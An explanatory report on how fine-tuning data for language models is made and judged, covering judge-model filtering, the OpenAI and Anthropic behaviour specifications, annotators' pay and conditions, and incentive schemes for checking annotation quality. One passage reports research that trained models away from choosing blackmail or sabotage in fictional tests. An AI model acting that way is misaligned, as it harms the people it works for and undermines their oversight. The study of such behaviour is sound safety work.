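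Some of the methods that Yu and colleagues review instead remove questions that are too hard for the student model, and others pick whichever of a teacher's responses is already most probable under the student. The second rule fits the data to the student, which should make learning easier. But a student that seldom abstains would give "I don't know" a low probability, so the rule would rarely pick it.

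### Letting a model's failures choose its lessons

Instella-MoE's developers used the model's own mistakes to choose part of its training data. After a first round of SFT, Liu and colleagues trained it on a further 512,000 examples from a large pool. The selection had three steps:

1. The model answered a separate set of mathematics and coding questions. A judge model compared each response with a reference answer and wrote an analysis of every failure.
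2. A larger model read the analyses and turned them into about 25 search queries for each subject, each with a weight for how much data it should bring in.
3. A program retrieved the examples closest in meaning to each query.

On one problem it failed, the student model had to find which regular polygons give a certain probability that three randomly chosen corners form an obtuse triangle. It worked through the hexagon case but never reached a general formula. The judge model recommended problems with worked derivations for any number of sides.

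The failures determined only part of the data. Random examples filled half of the mathematics and coding budgets and the whole budget for everything else. If mathematics had a budget of 100,000 examples, 50,000 would be random, and a query with a weight of 0.017 would retrieve 850 of the other 50,000.

Training on this selection instead of 512,000 examples drawn uniformly from the same pool raised the average over eleven benchmarks from 72.85 to 74.37. The largest gain was 4.8 points on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, even though the method targeted only mathematics and code. Some of the coding queries asked for strict output formats, which may explain part of that gain. Two mathematics scores fell slightly. With only one run of each kind, it's hard to know how much of the average gain another run would reproduce.

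The pipeline has no way to record that an admission of uncertainty was justified. The judge model is prompted to be a "strict answer verifier" and return true or false. An abstention would presumably count as a failure, as it would with a program that checks answers, and the analysis step would then be used to identify the skills the student lacked and the data that would teach them. This is mostly sensible for competition mathematics, where more practice can turn a failure into a right answer. For factual questions, the same process would respond to each abstention by looking for more examples of answers.

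### Feedback from written principles

A judge model can also work from a written list of principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model first wrote a response, criticised it using a principle and revised it. The revised responses became demonstrations. In a second stage, a model chose which of two responses better fitted a principle, and those choices were used to train a preference model, also called a reward model. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, while the AI feedback covered harmlessness.

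More recently, Apertus's developers wrote a Swiss AI Charter with 11 articles and surveyed 163 Swiss residents about it. Of the non-neutral responses, 97.3% were in favor of chatbots following the principles. Respondents ranked the article on verified facts and sound reasoning first by a clear margin.

A judge model, Qwen3-32B, then rated responses from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the Charter. The developers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each:

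$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,p(k)$$

If the model gives 60% to a rating of 7 and 40% to a rating of 4, the score is 5.8. To test these scores, the developers had the same model make a good response worse in steps and checked whether the ratings fell. This is a reasonable test of whether the judge model detects the decline in quality, but it can't show whether Swiss residents would have given similar ratings.

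The developers used Qwen3-32B to classify prompts as ideologically controversial or not. The 72,698 controversial prompts went to the Charter judge, and the other 380,537, which included factual questions with one correct answer, went to the existing reward model. So the developers did not directly use the article that residents ranked first to score responses to questions like the Marlow Fen one.

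Volunteers at two Swiss universities helped to choose this classifier by providing 800 labels. The labels were used to evaluate and calibrate the candidates, and the chosen classifier then labelled the full dataset (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, describes this as part of SFT, but according to the technical report, the classifier sorted prompts for the later preference stage.

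The classifier matched the human labels 73% of the time. Any two volunteers agreed on only 66% of items, and all of them agreed on 52%, so part of the classifier's error is due to the question having no clear answer. If the 73% rate held for the whole set, the classifier would still have sorted about one prompt in four differently from the volunteers and sent each of those prompts to a different scorer.

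### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* shows that the first version, from 2024, already included "Express uncertainty" among its default behaviours. That version ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking puts abstention above any error, but it does not determine how sure a model should be before it answers, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before.

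The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" at the guideline level, and "Do not lie" and the rule against factual errors at the user level. A user can override a user-level rule with an instruction, but context alone can override a guideline. A model asked for a one-word answer might therefore drop a hedge even though the user didn't ask for more confidence.

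*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the equivalent for Anthropic's models. It asks Claude to be calibrated and to acknowledge when it doesn't know something, but it also criticises "hedge-everything" help. It treats "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy or placate people, as a breach of honesty. Honesty generally comes before helpfulness when the two conflict, although the document asks Claude to weigh them together rather than apply the order mechanically.

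Both companies ask for roughly what a careful user would want. It's harder to find out how their guidelines become training data. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that it intended to use the Model Spec to guide the researchers and data labelers who create RLHF data. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described a more direct method for safety policies in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). A model answered prompts that included the policy text, a judge model that was also given the policy filtered the answers, and the researchers removed the policy from the prompts before training. This method could work for a rule about uncertainty, but the paper is about when to refuse harmful requests.

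According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the constitution to create many kinds of synthetic data, including conversations, responses that fit its values and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic also used the text more directly in training. Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) recounts that a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values before Anthropic had published it, and that Askell confirmed the document was part of training.

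Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give a step-by-step account for one dataset. They wanted to stop models from choosing blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests. Their most efficient data consisted of conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical problem:

1. The researchers split the constitution into smaller sections.
2. They generated scenarios in which a user faces a difficult choice.
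3. Claude drafted the user's prompt.
4. Claude reviewed the prompt, with guidance on how to improve it.
5. A model wrote a response, under extra instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better.

Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the tests. The last step mattered most. Without it, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. Leaving out the review of the prompts raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

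The same process may not teach calibration on factual questions. A reviewing model can judge advice about an ethical problem from the conversation and the principle. To judge whether "Edith Garner" deserves an "I think", it also needs information about how reliably the model in training can recall the name. The constitution doesn't contain that information, and the reviewer's own recall is a poor guide if the two models differ.

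Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned facts about the constitution better from ordinary documents than from chats containing the same information, another sign that format matters. The researchers suspect that training on chats about unfamiliar facts may partly teach a model that the assistant makes things up. They did not isolate this cause, but if they are right, even a factually correct demonstration could encourage guessing.

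### Does a judge model have incentives?

A judge model's training and prompt lead it to score some kinds of response higher than others. Strictly speaking, it has no incentives while it filters data, because it gains nothing from a high or low score and its parameters don't change. An annotator who could lose work after failing a check does have a reason to judge differently. The model also doesn't get tired or hurry to finish a batch.

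Kutasov and colleagues filtered about 10,000 transcripts of good behaviour. When they used a prompted judge model as the filter, training on the transcripts reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Using the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well. The researchers think this was because the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of how to behave in such situations. Similarly, a judge model that learned from people who favoured confident answers could carry their preference into new data long after their paid work had ended.

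A developer can change a judge model's prompt much more easily than a vendor can retrain its annotators, and one edit would apply to millions of examples at once. Instella-MoE's judge model had to choose between true and false, Apertus's had to give a number without explaining it, and LFM2's scored accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. Any of these prompts could reward a justified "I don't know", and some developers do grade honesty with more detailed criteria. But a new prompt can't give the judge model a fact it lacks, so the model may still prefer a confident wrong answer, just as an annotator who can't check the answer might.

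If a single judge model has a bias, such as always ranking confident answers first, it also affects every comparison, whereas one of InstructGPT's 40 or so annotators could affect only a small share. Liquid AI's use of several models reduces this risk if the models make different mistakes, but models that learned from similar web text, or from each other's outputs, may well make the same ones.

The developer does have an incentive to raise benchmark scores. Apertus's team revised its SFT mixture eight times and evaluated each version on benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues assessed their selection method by the average score on eleven benchmarks. None of those eleven benchmarks tests whether a model abstains when it should. A judge model that removed every "I don't know" from the examples could look like an improvement if the scores went up.

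### The decisions people still make

People still choose the sources, sometimes for reasons that a judge model would not assess. The Apertus developers removed data with unsuitable licences even though doing so in a trial with an existing set of demonstrations lowered the average score over 13 benchmarks from 0.443 to 0.417. People at Liquid AI accepted or rejected whole datasets after looking at a subset. Liu and colleagues chose the questions on which their model could fail, the subjects to target and the share of random examples. Anthropic's staff wrote most of the constitution, although its list of authors includes "several Claude models".

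People also choose the judge models, write their prompts and set the cut-offs, but they read only a small fraction of the examples that get through. Many of the decisions that affect uncertainty are therefore small technical ones. Liquid AI could exempt honest abstentions from its refusal filter, Liu and colleagues could let their judge model return a third verdict for a justified "I don't know", and the Apertus team could send factual prompts to the Charter judge as well. Each change would take a few lines of text or code, but someone would first have to notice that the existing lines already affect how models handle uncertainty.

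## The annotators: who they are and on what terms they work

Models now do much of the writing and judging, but laboratories buy far more human work than they did in 2022. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. In August 2026, Mercor, a data vendor founded in 2023, was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times. Nobody has published a reliable count for the whole industry. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature in The Verge, cited a rough estimate from investors and insiders that laboratories would spend more than $10 billion on training data that year.

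### Who does the work

Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who interviewed data workers from 30 countries, found that they are generally between 18 and 30 and earn little for their level of education. Most live in low-wage countries. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published by Dawn, describes his findings and the experience of Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five platforms. The report covers people who label images, for example for self-driving cars, as well as those who train assistants.

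In the United States, general annotators rate search results and chatbot responses, check facts and write prompts. Many work on Google's products for vendors such as Telus and GlobalLogic. GlobalLogic also uses at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the nonprofit TechEquity. Someone who rates responses for Google may therefore have two companies between them and Google.

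Professionals are the newest large group of annotators. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* found job postings for litigators, doctors, air traffic controllers and improv actors. AI labs also hire journalists to judge whether a text is clear and accurate, work that Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* compares to editing. Many of these people have few better options. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, as well as people with full-time jobs who want extra income. Slashdot's *College Grads Are Pursuing a New Career Path*, a summary of a July 2025 Bloomberg article, links the supply of graduates to cuts in federal research funding and a weak entry-level job market.

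The vendors differ in whom they recruit. Mercor and Handshake mainly recruit people with professional or academic credentials. Surge AI runs a platform called DataAnnotation, and Scale AI runs Outlier for specialists and Remotasks for simpler tasks. Laboratories use Prolific when they want a broad mix of languages, cultures or personality traits, according to Sacra's *Human Data Vendors as Infrastructure*.

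All the large developers use several vendors and can switch between them quickly. When Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI in June 2025, rival laboratories moved work elsewhere, and demand at Handshake, another vendor, tripled. Annotators can lose projects because of such switches, regardless of the quality of their work.

### From ranking responses to writing rubrics

Annotators still rank responses, and Surge AI's chief executive says demand for the older kinds of data keeps growing. But a ranking is a crude signal. *Feeding the machine* points out that a model can more easily learn to compliment the user's question than to check its facts against reliable sources. Ranking by experts has often just made responses sound more expert.

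Training on code worked better because a program can test whether code runs. A legal brief has no such test, so laboratories pay professionals to write rubrics instead. A rubric lists the criteria for a good response to one prompt, and a person or a judge model can score any response against it. One question in a medical benchmark from OpenAI concerns an unresponsive neighbour. Its rubric gives credit for telling the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and contains 16 other criteria.

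According to *Feeding the machine*, annotators often spend 10 hours or more on one rubric, and laboratories order tens or hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a training run. At 10 hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours. Mercor told CBS News that its jobs pay $105 an hour on average. At that rate, the order would cost about $105 million before the vendor's margin.

Rubrics also change what an annotator can convey about uncertainty. An annotator can rank a hedged response first without saying whether the hedge was the reason, whereas a rubric lets them credit hedging explicitly. But if they don't think to include it, a response that admits doubt gets no credit for doing so.

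### One task from assignment to review

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in this supply chain for *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature in The Verge that Longreads recommended to its readers. One of them, whom he calls Katya, was a former freelance journalist. Mercor had her interview on camera with an AI interviewer. It then offered her a contract that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined a project on which hundreds of people were already working, and each task went through the same steps:

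1. The annotator wrote a prompt that someone might send to a chatbot.
2. The annotator wrote the ideal response.
3. The annotator turned the qualities of that response into a detailed checklist.
4. Other workers reviewed the result.

Each task took several hours. Katya enjoyed the work and thought the pay was very good, but she never learned which company's model she was training. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

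On a later project, she did nearly the same work for $8 an hour less, but her prompt also had to make the model fail. Workers call such prompts "stumpers", and laboratories order them to avoid paying for examples of what a model can already do. The Marlow Fen question would make a good stumper, with "Edith Garner" as both the ideal response and a checklist item. Ordering stumpers would then pair a question the model can't answer with a confident answer, as the difficulty filter in *s1* does.

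Other people grade rubrics, use them to grade responses, or write the reasoning behind an ideal response in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. The laboratory trains a model on a batch and checks the effect before ordering more.

### What the work pays

The highest published rates come mostly from advertisements. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys that rate. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, another summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that Surge AI offers startup chief executives and venture capitalists up to $1,000 an hour. Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an interview with Mercor's chief executive, cites $150 an hour for poets, and The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) cites up to $250 for a dermatologist.

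| Work | Pay in US dollars | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small labeling tasks, one worker in Colombia | $0.05 to $0.25 a task | October 2025 | Dawn |
| General data work in the US | $15 an hour (median in a survey) | April to July 2025 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Surge AI's DataAnnotation platform | about $30 an hour | 2025 | *Feeding the machine* |
| Biology, Malay or coding in Spanish, on Outlier | $30 to $50 an hour | October 2025 | Dawn |
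| Generalists who check AI search output, through Mercor | $50 an hour | undated | CBS News |
| Graduates in specialised fields | $30 to $160 an hour | July 2025 | Slashdot |
| Dermatologists, through Mercor | up to $250 an hour | January 2026 | The Lowdown Blog |
| Psychiatry experts, through Mercor | up to $350 an hour | undated | CBS News |
| Civil rights attorneys | $400 an hour | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
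| Startup chief executives and venture capitalists, through Surge AI | up to $1,000 an hour | November 2025 | Slashdot |

What contractors earn depends on their hours as well as their hourly rate. Mercor's $4 million a day comes to about $133 for each of its 30,000 contractors, which would pay for about an hour and a quarter of work at the company's average rate of $105 an hour. Either most contractors work few hours, or the average hour worked pays well below $105. Both may be true, since the best-paid listings probably need few people. Mercor also ran a project for Meta in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour.

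Accounts of the lowest pay conflict. AFP reported that Remotasks pays around one cent for tasks that can take several hours. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage in every country where it operates. If AFP's report is accurate, Scale AI's claim can't be true of all the company's work.

### A survey of US data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025) has the most detailed figures on general annotators in the US. Between April and July 2025, TechEquity and the union, which is part of the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The union released the results on 30 September.

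TechEquity and AWU-CWA tested their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* on union members, then shared it on social media and through workers' networks. The survey's introduction listed supporting worker organisations as one of its aims. People with complaints were therefore more likely to see the survey and answer it, so the percentages can't represent all US annotators. Respondents' jobs also varied, from evaluating language models to rating search results and moderating content.

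They reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer. Part-time employees earned a median of $14.60 an hour and full-time employees $21. Independent contractors earned about as much as full-time employees, but US law doesn't guarantee them a minimum wage or overtime pay. Contractors made up about a fifth of the sample, but vendors that recruit professionals usually hire them as contractors, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

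The wage figure leaves out a lot of unpaid time. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% were paid for waiting. Someone with 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid hours earns $11.76 an hour overall. Only 22 respondents had calculated their own effective pay, and 16 of them (73%) believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

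Training was also unpaid for 26% of respondents and 56% of the contractors. More than half received nothing for the time they spent on qualification tests. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, includes similar accounts that Outlier mostly doesn't pay for training and meetings.

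In the report's survey, 46% of respondents said they received tasks for which they lacked adequate training several times a week or more, which is a lot for people whose judgements may go into a model. The report's summary puts the share who regularly receive such tasks at 87%, but this seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never", many of whom received them only about once a month.

### Time limits, unclear scores and removal

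Of the survey's respondents, 69% had a target time for each task, and more than half of that group said it was often too short to do the task accurately. In interviews, a Telus worker described getting five minutes' pay to review videos that could last three hours, and a former Outlier worker described tasks that expired at the time limit and then paid nothing. These are extreme individual accounts, but the survey result suggests that having too little time is common.

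Another interviewee checks facts all day on Google projects and has five minutes for each task. In that time, an annotator could run a few searches for the Marlow Fen post office but might not find the one page with the answer. They would then have to judge the confident answer "Edith Garner" without knowing whether it was right.

Quality scores add to the pressure because annotators often don't know how to earn a good one. Only 14% of respondents found the standards for keeping their job completely clear, and 36% found them very unclear. Some said they never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business recalled that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down one of their responses. Managers preferred that workers raise their average by doing more tasks rather than appeal. A reviewer without the relevant expertise might also see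 a specialist's justified hedge as a failure to answer.

InstructGPT's contractors could ask OpenAI's researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Annotators at today's vendors often can't do that, because they don't know who the client is. Job postings typically leave out the laboratory's name, and workers must sign non-disclosure agreements. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a reality television producer he calls Chris, said that workers who asked for guidance at Mercor could get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment."

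Losing access to work was common among the survey's respondents. Of them, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. According to Dzieza, people on DataAnnotation may log in one day to find no tasks and no explanation, which workers call "the dash of death". Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter, wrote in an essay excerpted by Longreads that four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026.

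Dzieza traces much of this to the way laboratories order data. A laboratory tests one batch and then changes its instructions for the next. If the new instructions make each task slower, the vendor's original cost estimate is too low, and it may cut pay or push people to work faster. Nearly every Mercor worker he interviewed said that demands had grown while time and pay shrank. In November 2025, Mercor ended the Meta project early and invited the same people to do the same job for $16 an hour, 24% less than before. The new rate was below the minimum wage in some states, including California, and a supervisor wrote that people in those states who were already on the project could keep working at that rate.

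Mercor's contractors must also install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to do the work. Chris said it recorded his time to the second, so he switched it off while he read instructions and worked unpaid when he went over the target. If many people do this, the vendor's records will make the targets look realistic. A retail expert whose target had fallen from eight hours to three and a half also switched the software off. She asked chatbots to help write her stumpers, which the client would have received as the work of a human expert.

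Mercor told Dzieza that its work consists of contracts that can "extend, pause, or end at any time", and confidentiality agreements are standard across the industry. It's less certain why particular people lose their places. Chris saw colleagues admit that they had gone over a target time and then disappear the next day, but he couldn't know why. For annotators who want to keep working, the suspicion that people are dropped for going over time may matter as much as the actual policy.

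Courts are being asked to decide whether these workers are really independent contractors. Dzieza counted three class-action lawsuits against Mercor in six months. In all three, the plaintiffs argue that the company controls its workers too closely to treat them as contractors. Surge AI and Scale AI have faced similar suits, and Scale AI was settling.

### The vendors' replies and the appeal of the work

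Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. The company responded to Fowler's essay by saying it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change", and other platforms replied similarly. Scale AI declined to discuss the court cases but told AFP that it warns workers about disturbing content, lets them leave a task at any point and offers mental-health resources.

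Many annotators also like the work or depend on its flexibility. In the union's survey, 34% of respondents reported a disability, and interviewees said they could earn money from home around illness or childcare. Many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. A few people earn a lot. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month.

Some specialists also care about the purpose of the work. Robin Palmer, a screenwriter who spends 30 hours a week on Mercor projects, told CBS News that the work was like watching a student improve. Mike Prokop, an anesthesiologist who has also worked with Mercor, said he was teaching models to reason like an expert so that they would stop presenting falsehoods as facts. An annotator with that aim has a personal reason to prefer an honest "I don't know" to a confident mistake, even if the project's rubric gives no credit for that answer.

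## What annotators are paid to do: effort, checks and agreement

Prokop's wish to stop models from presenting falsehoods as facts may affect how he judges a response, but so do his instructions, his pay and what he has time to check. When a comparison includes an "I don't know", it helps to keep four questions apart:

- Does the guideline tell annotators to reward admissions of uncertainty?
- Do annotators earn more by rewarding them?
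- Do annotators like such answers in the first place?
- Can annotators tell when one is warranted?

The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to the rest. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's annotators to reward epistemic humility, but they describe no extra pay for doing so, and the instruction couldn't help anyone find out who ran the Marlow Fen post office. Even when an annotator has read the rule, agrees with it and knows the answer, pay can discourage them from following it if doing so loses them money.

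### Hidden effort

A laboratory can see which response an annotator preferred but not how carefully they compared the two. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work it can't fully observe. In the paper's model, the annotator chooses the probability $\eta$ of handling each comparison carefully, and the laboratory never sees $\eta$. When careful, the annotator picks each response as often as people in general would, and otherwise picks either response with equal probability.

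The annotator wants to maximise $G(w) - E(\eta)$, where $w$ is the payment, $G$ is how much the annotator values it and $E$ is the burden of the effort $\eta$. The laboratory wants to maximise $\mu(\eta) - w$, where $\mu$ is the value of careful labels. Extra care gets more burdensome as $\eta$ approaches 1, and each extra dollar matters a little less to the annotator than the one before.

Annotators can have little financial reason to be careful. As a rough example, suppose finding the local-history page about Marlow Fen takes 20 minutes beyond the time limit. At $15 an hour, the median wage in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, that is $5 of unpaid work. Suppose also that the vendor checks one task in ten and pays a $2 bonus for each checked task that is right. If the search raises the annotator's chance of being right from 50% to 100%, it adds 10 cents to their expected pay.

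### A bonus for passing the check

A common way to check effort is to mix in golden questions, which look like ordinary tasks but have labels that the laboratory already knows. Under a binary contract, annotators receive base pay plus a fixed bonus if they get enough of the golden questions right. Suppose a careful annotator always gets a golden question right and a careless one gets it right half the time. The expected share of right answers is then $(1+\eta)/2$, and the chance of earning the bonus follows from the binomial distribution:

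| Tasks done carefully | Golden questions right, on average | Chance of a bonus for 16 of 20 | Chance of a bonus for 160 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 75% | 41% | 6% |
| 70% | 85% | 83% | 98% |
| 90% | 95% | 99.7% | almost 100% |

A bonus based on 20 golden questions distinguishes an annotator who is right 85% of the time from one who guesses. Using 200 questions identifies half-careful annotators much more reliably, but weakens the incentive to do better than the bonus threshold requires. Going from 70% to 90% care raises the chance of a bonus by 17 percentage points with 20 questions, but by only about 2 with 200. A sensible annotator would therefore aim only a little above the threshold.

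*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If annotators never adjusted their effort, the role of luck in who gets the bonus would shrink exponentially as the number of golden questions, $n$, grew. Because they do adjust, it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$.

That luck is costly to the laboratory. In the ideal case, it could observe care directly and pay for exactly the amount it wanted. In practice, an annotator who dislikes risk needs higher pay to accept the chance of losing a bonus through bad luck. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate how fast the laboratory's loss, compared with the ideal, falls as it checks more tasks. It falls in proportion to

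$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n \log n}} \ \text{ for a binary contract, and } \ \frac{1}{I\,n} \ \text{ for a linear one,}$$

where $I$, the Fisher information, measures how much a single check reveals about the annotator's care. A linear contract has no bar and pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss by about 56% under a binary contract and 75% under a linear one, and no other kind of contract improves at a faster rate. The linear contract has its own drawback, which Liu, Cai and colleagues point out: it gives the laboratory less definite control over how careful the annotator will be.

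If annotators didn't mind risk at all, a linear contract could reach the ideal with a single check, but people earning $15 an hour probably do mind risk.

### The experiment on Prolific

Liu, Cai and colleagues also tested golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person compared nine pairs of responses and chose the safer one in each. Two of the nine were golden questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which response to select, a common attention check in surveys.

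| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven tasks, people who passed | Accuracy on the other seven tasks, people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary tasks | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Told people what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions were better at identifying careful annotators, which makes sense because someone can obey an instruction without thinking about the responses. But the difference between the two gaps is weak evidence, because each group had 45 people and each person did only seven other tasks. The experiment also can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered it. With only two golden questions, a person who clicked at random would collect the bonus a quarter of the time.

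### When the check is another person's opinion

Many comparisons have no known label, so a vendor may check an annotator against an expert, a reviewer or a second annotator. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reprints a report by Varsha Bansal in which a GlobalLogic worker says that several of Google's raters received the same cases and met to reach consensus if their ratings didn't match. According to the worker, the more domineering rater would bully the other into changing their answers. The report doesn't mention a financial penalty for disagreeing, but meetings take time, and another rater's limit for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words had already fallen from 30 minutes to 15.

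Suppose pay does depend on agreement, and 70% of reviewers prefer a confident name for the Marlow Fen postmaster to "I don't know". An annotator who chooses "I don't know" is then paid 30% of the time, whether they chose it after an hour in the archives or by accident. An annotator who chooses the confident name is paid 70% of the time, and one who flips a coin is paid 50% of the time.

This is a strange result for a system that is meant to detect carelessness, and it follows from the model in *How Humans Help LLMs*. If a careful annotator prefers one response with probability $p$ and the expert prefers it with probability $p_e$, the chance that the annotator and the expert agree is

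$$\frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p - \tfrac12\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac12\right)$$

When the annotator and the expert both strongly favour the same response, $c$ is close to 1, and a careful annotator agrees with the expert much more often than a careless one. When both are nearly indifferent, $c$ is close to 0, and the check barely distinguishes careful work from careless work. If each prefers the same response only 60% of the time, a careful annotator agrees with the expert 52% of the time and a careless one 50%. When they lean in opposite directions, $c$ is negative. For example, if the annotator would prefer "I don't know" 80% of the time and the expert would prefer it 30% of the time, the annotator agrees with the expert 38% of the time when careful and 50% when careless.

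Liu, Wang and colleagues think annotators and experts are unlikely to disagree on most comparisons, and they are probably right. But $c$ can be positive on average and still negative for a small class of questions. If those are the questions where "I don't know" is one of the options, an annotator would do well by being careful in general but learning to prefer the confident answer on them.

Expert checks are also expensive. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, a laboratory would need experts to check between 100 and 500 of an annotator's labels to judge fairly reliably how careful the annotator is. That is about 10% to 50% of the labels they assume an annotator produces in a week. A laboratory that could afford this could have the experts label the data instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts' work.

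### Can a golden question test "I don't know"?

Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that golden questions need clear answers, since nobody can tell a thoughtful choice from a random one when opinion is evenly split. They use a reward model to estimate the probability that people would prefer each response, and keep the comparisons with estimates furthest from 50%. Experts can then review the selection. On most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model matched human labels more than 90% of the time for the tenth of comparisons with the most extreme estimates.

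This method would probably reject the Marlow Fen comparison. If annotators split 70 to 30 on it, an accurate reward model would give a probability of 70%. The two golden questions in the Prolific experiment had probabilities above 99.99%. The method is most likely to accept comparisons that don't require annotators to weigh an honest doubt against a plausible guess.

The resulting set could even reward a bias. Suppose the more confident response is the right choice in 18 of 20 golden questions. An annotator who always picks the more confident response gets 18 right and earns the bonus every time, without checking any facts. The model doesn't allow for this kind of carelessness because it assumes that careless annotators choose at random.

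A laboratory can write a golden question where the less informative answer is clearly better. One of the nine tasks on Prolific asked for a businessman's home address. One response gave a street address, while the other said that no home address was public and gave a company's address instead. The second is presumably the right choice, but for privacy reasons, since the researchers asked which response was safer. To test uncertainty, a laboratory could ask who won a chess tournament that never took place. Any name would be wrong, and an annotator who searched for the tournament would have good reason to choose "I don't know".

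Besides adding questions that test uncertainty, the laboratory would need to set a separate pass mark for them. If four of 20 golden questions tested uncertainty and the bonus required 16 correct answers, an annotator could get all four wrong and still collect the bonus. The laboratory would also need a steady supply of new golden questions, because annotators who learn to recognise the old ones can save their effort for those.

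### Asking the same person twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose another check that needs neither an expert nor a known answer. The laboratory gives an annotator some comparisons twice and counts how often the two labels match. They match half the time if the annotator is careless and with probability $1 - \delta/2$ if the annotator is careful, where $\delta$ allows for some inconsistency even when paying attention. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a careful annotator gives the same label 95% of the time.

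Checking annotators against their own earlier answers removes the penalty for holding a minority view. Someone who always prefers an honest "I don't know" to a guess passes as easily as someone who always prefers the guess. But a person who always picks the longer response without reading either one also passes, and so does a person who remembers their first answer and repeats it. A careful annotator who is torn between two responses may fail, because if they would choose each one half the time, their two answers will match only about half the time.

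*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such inconsistency is common. It examines two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, some annotators rated nearly identical exchanges more than once, and their scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points.

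In one of their examples, an annotator scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply could look balanced or evasive, depending on which consideration the annotator had in mind. Judging uncertainty is a similar problem, because an annotator could also see a hedged answer about Marlow Fen as either balanced or evasive.

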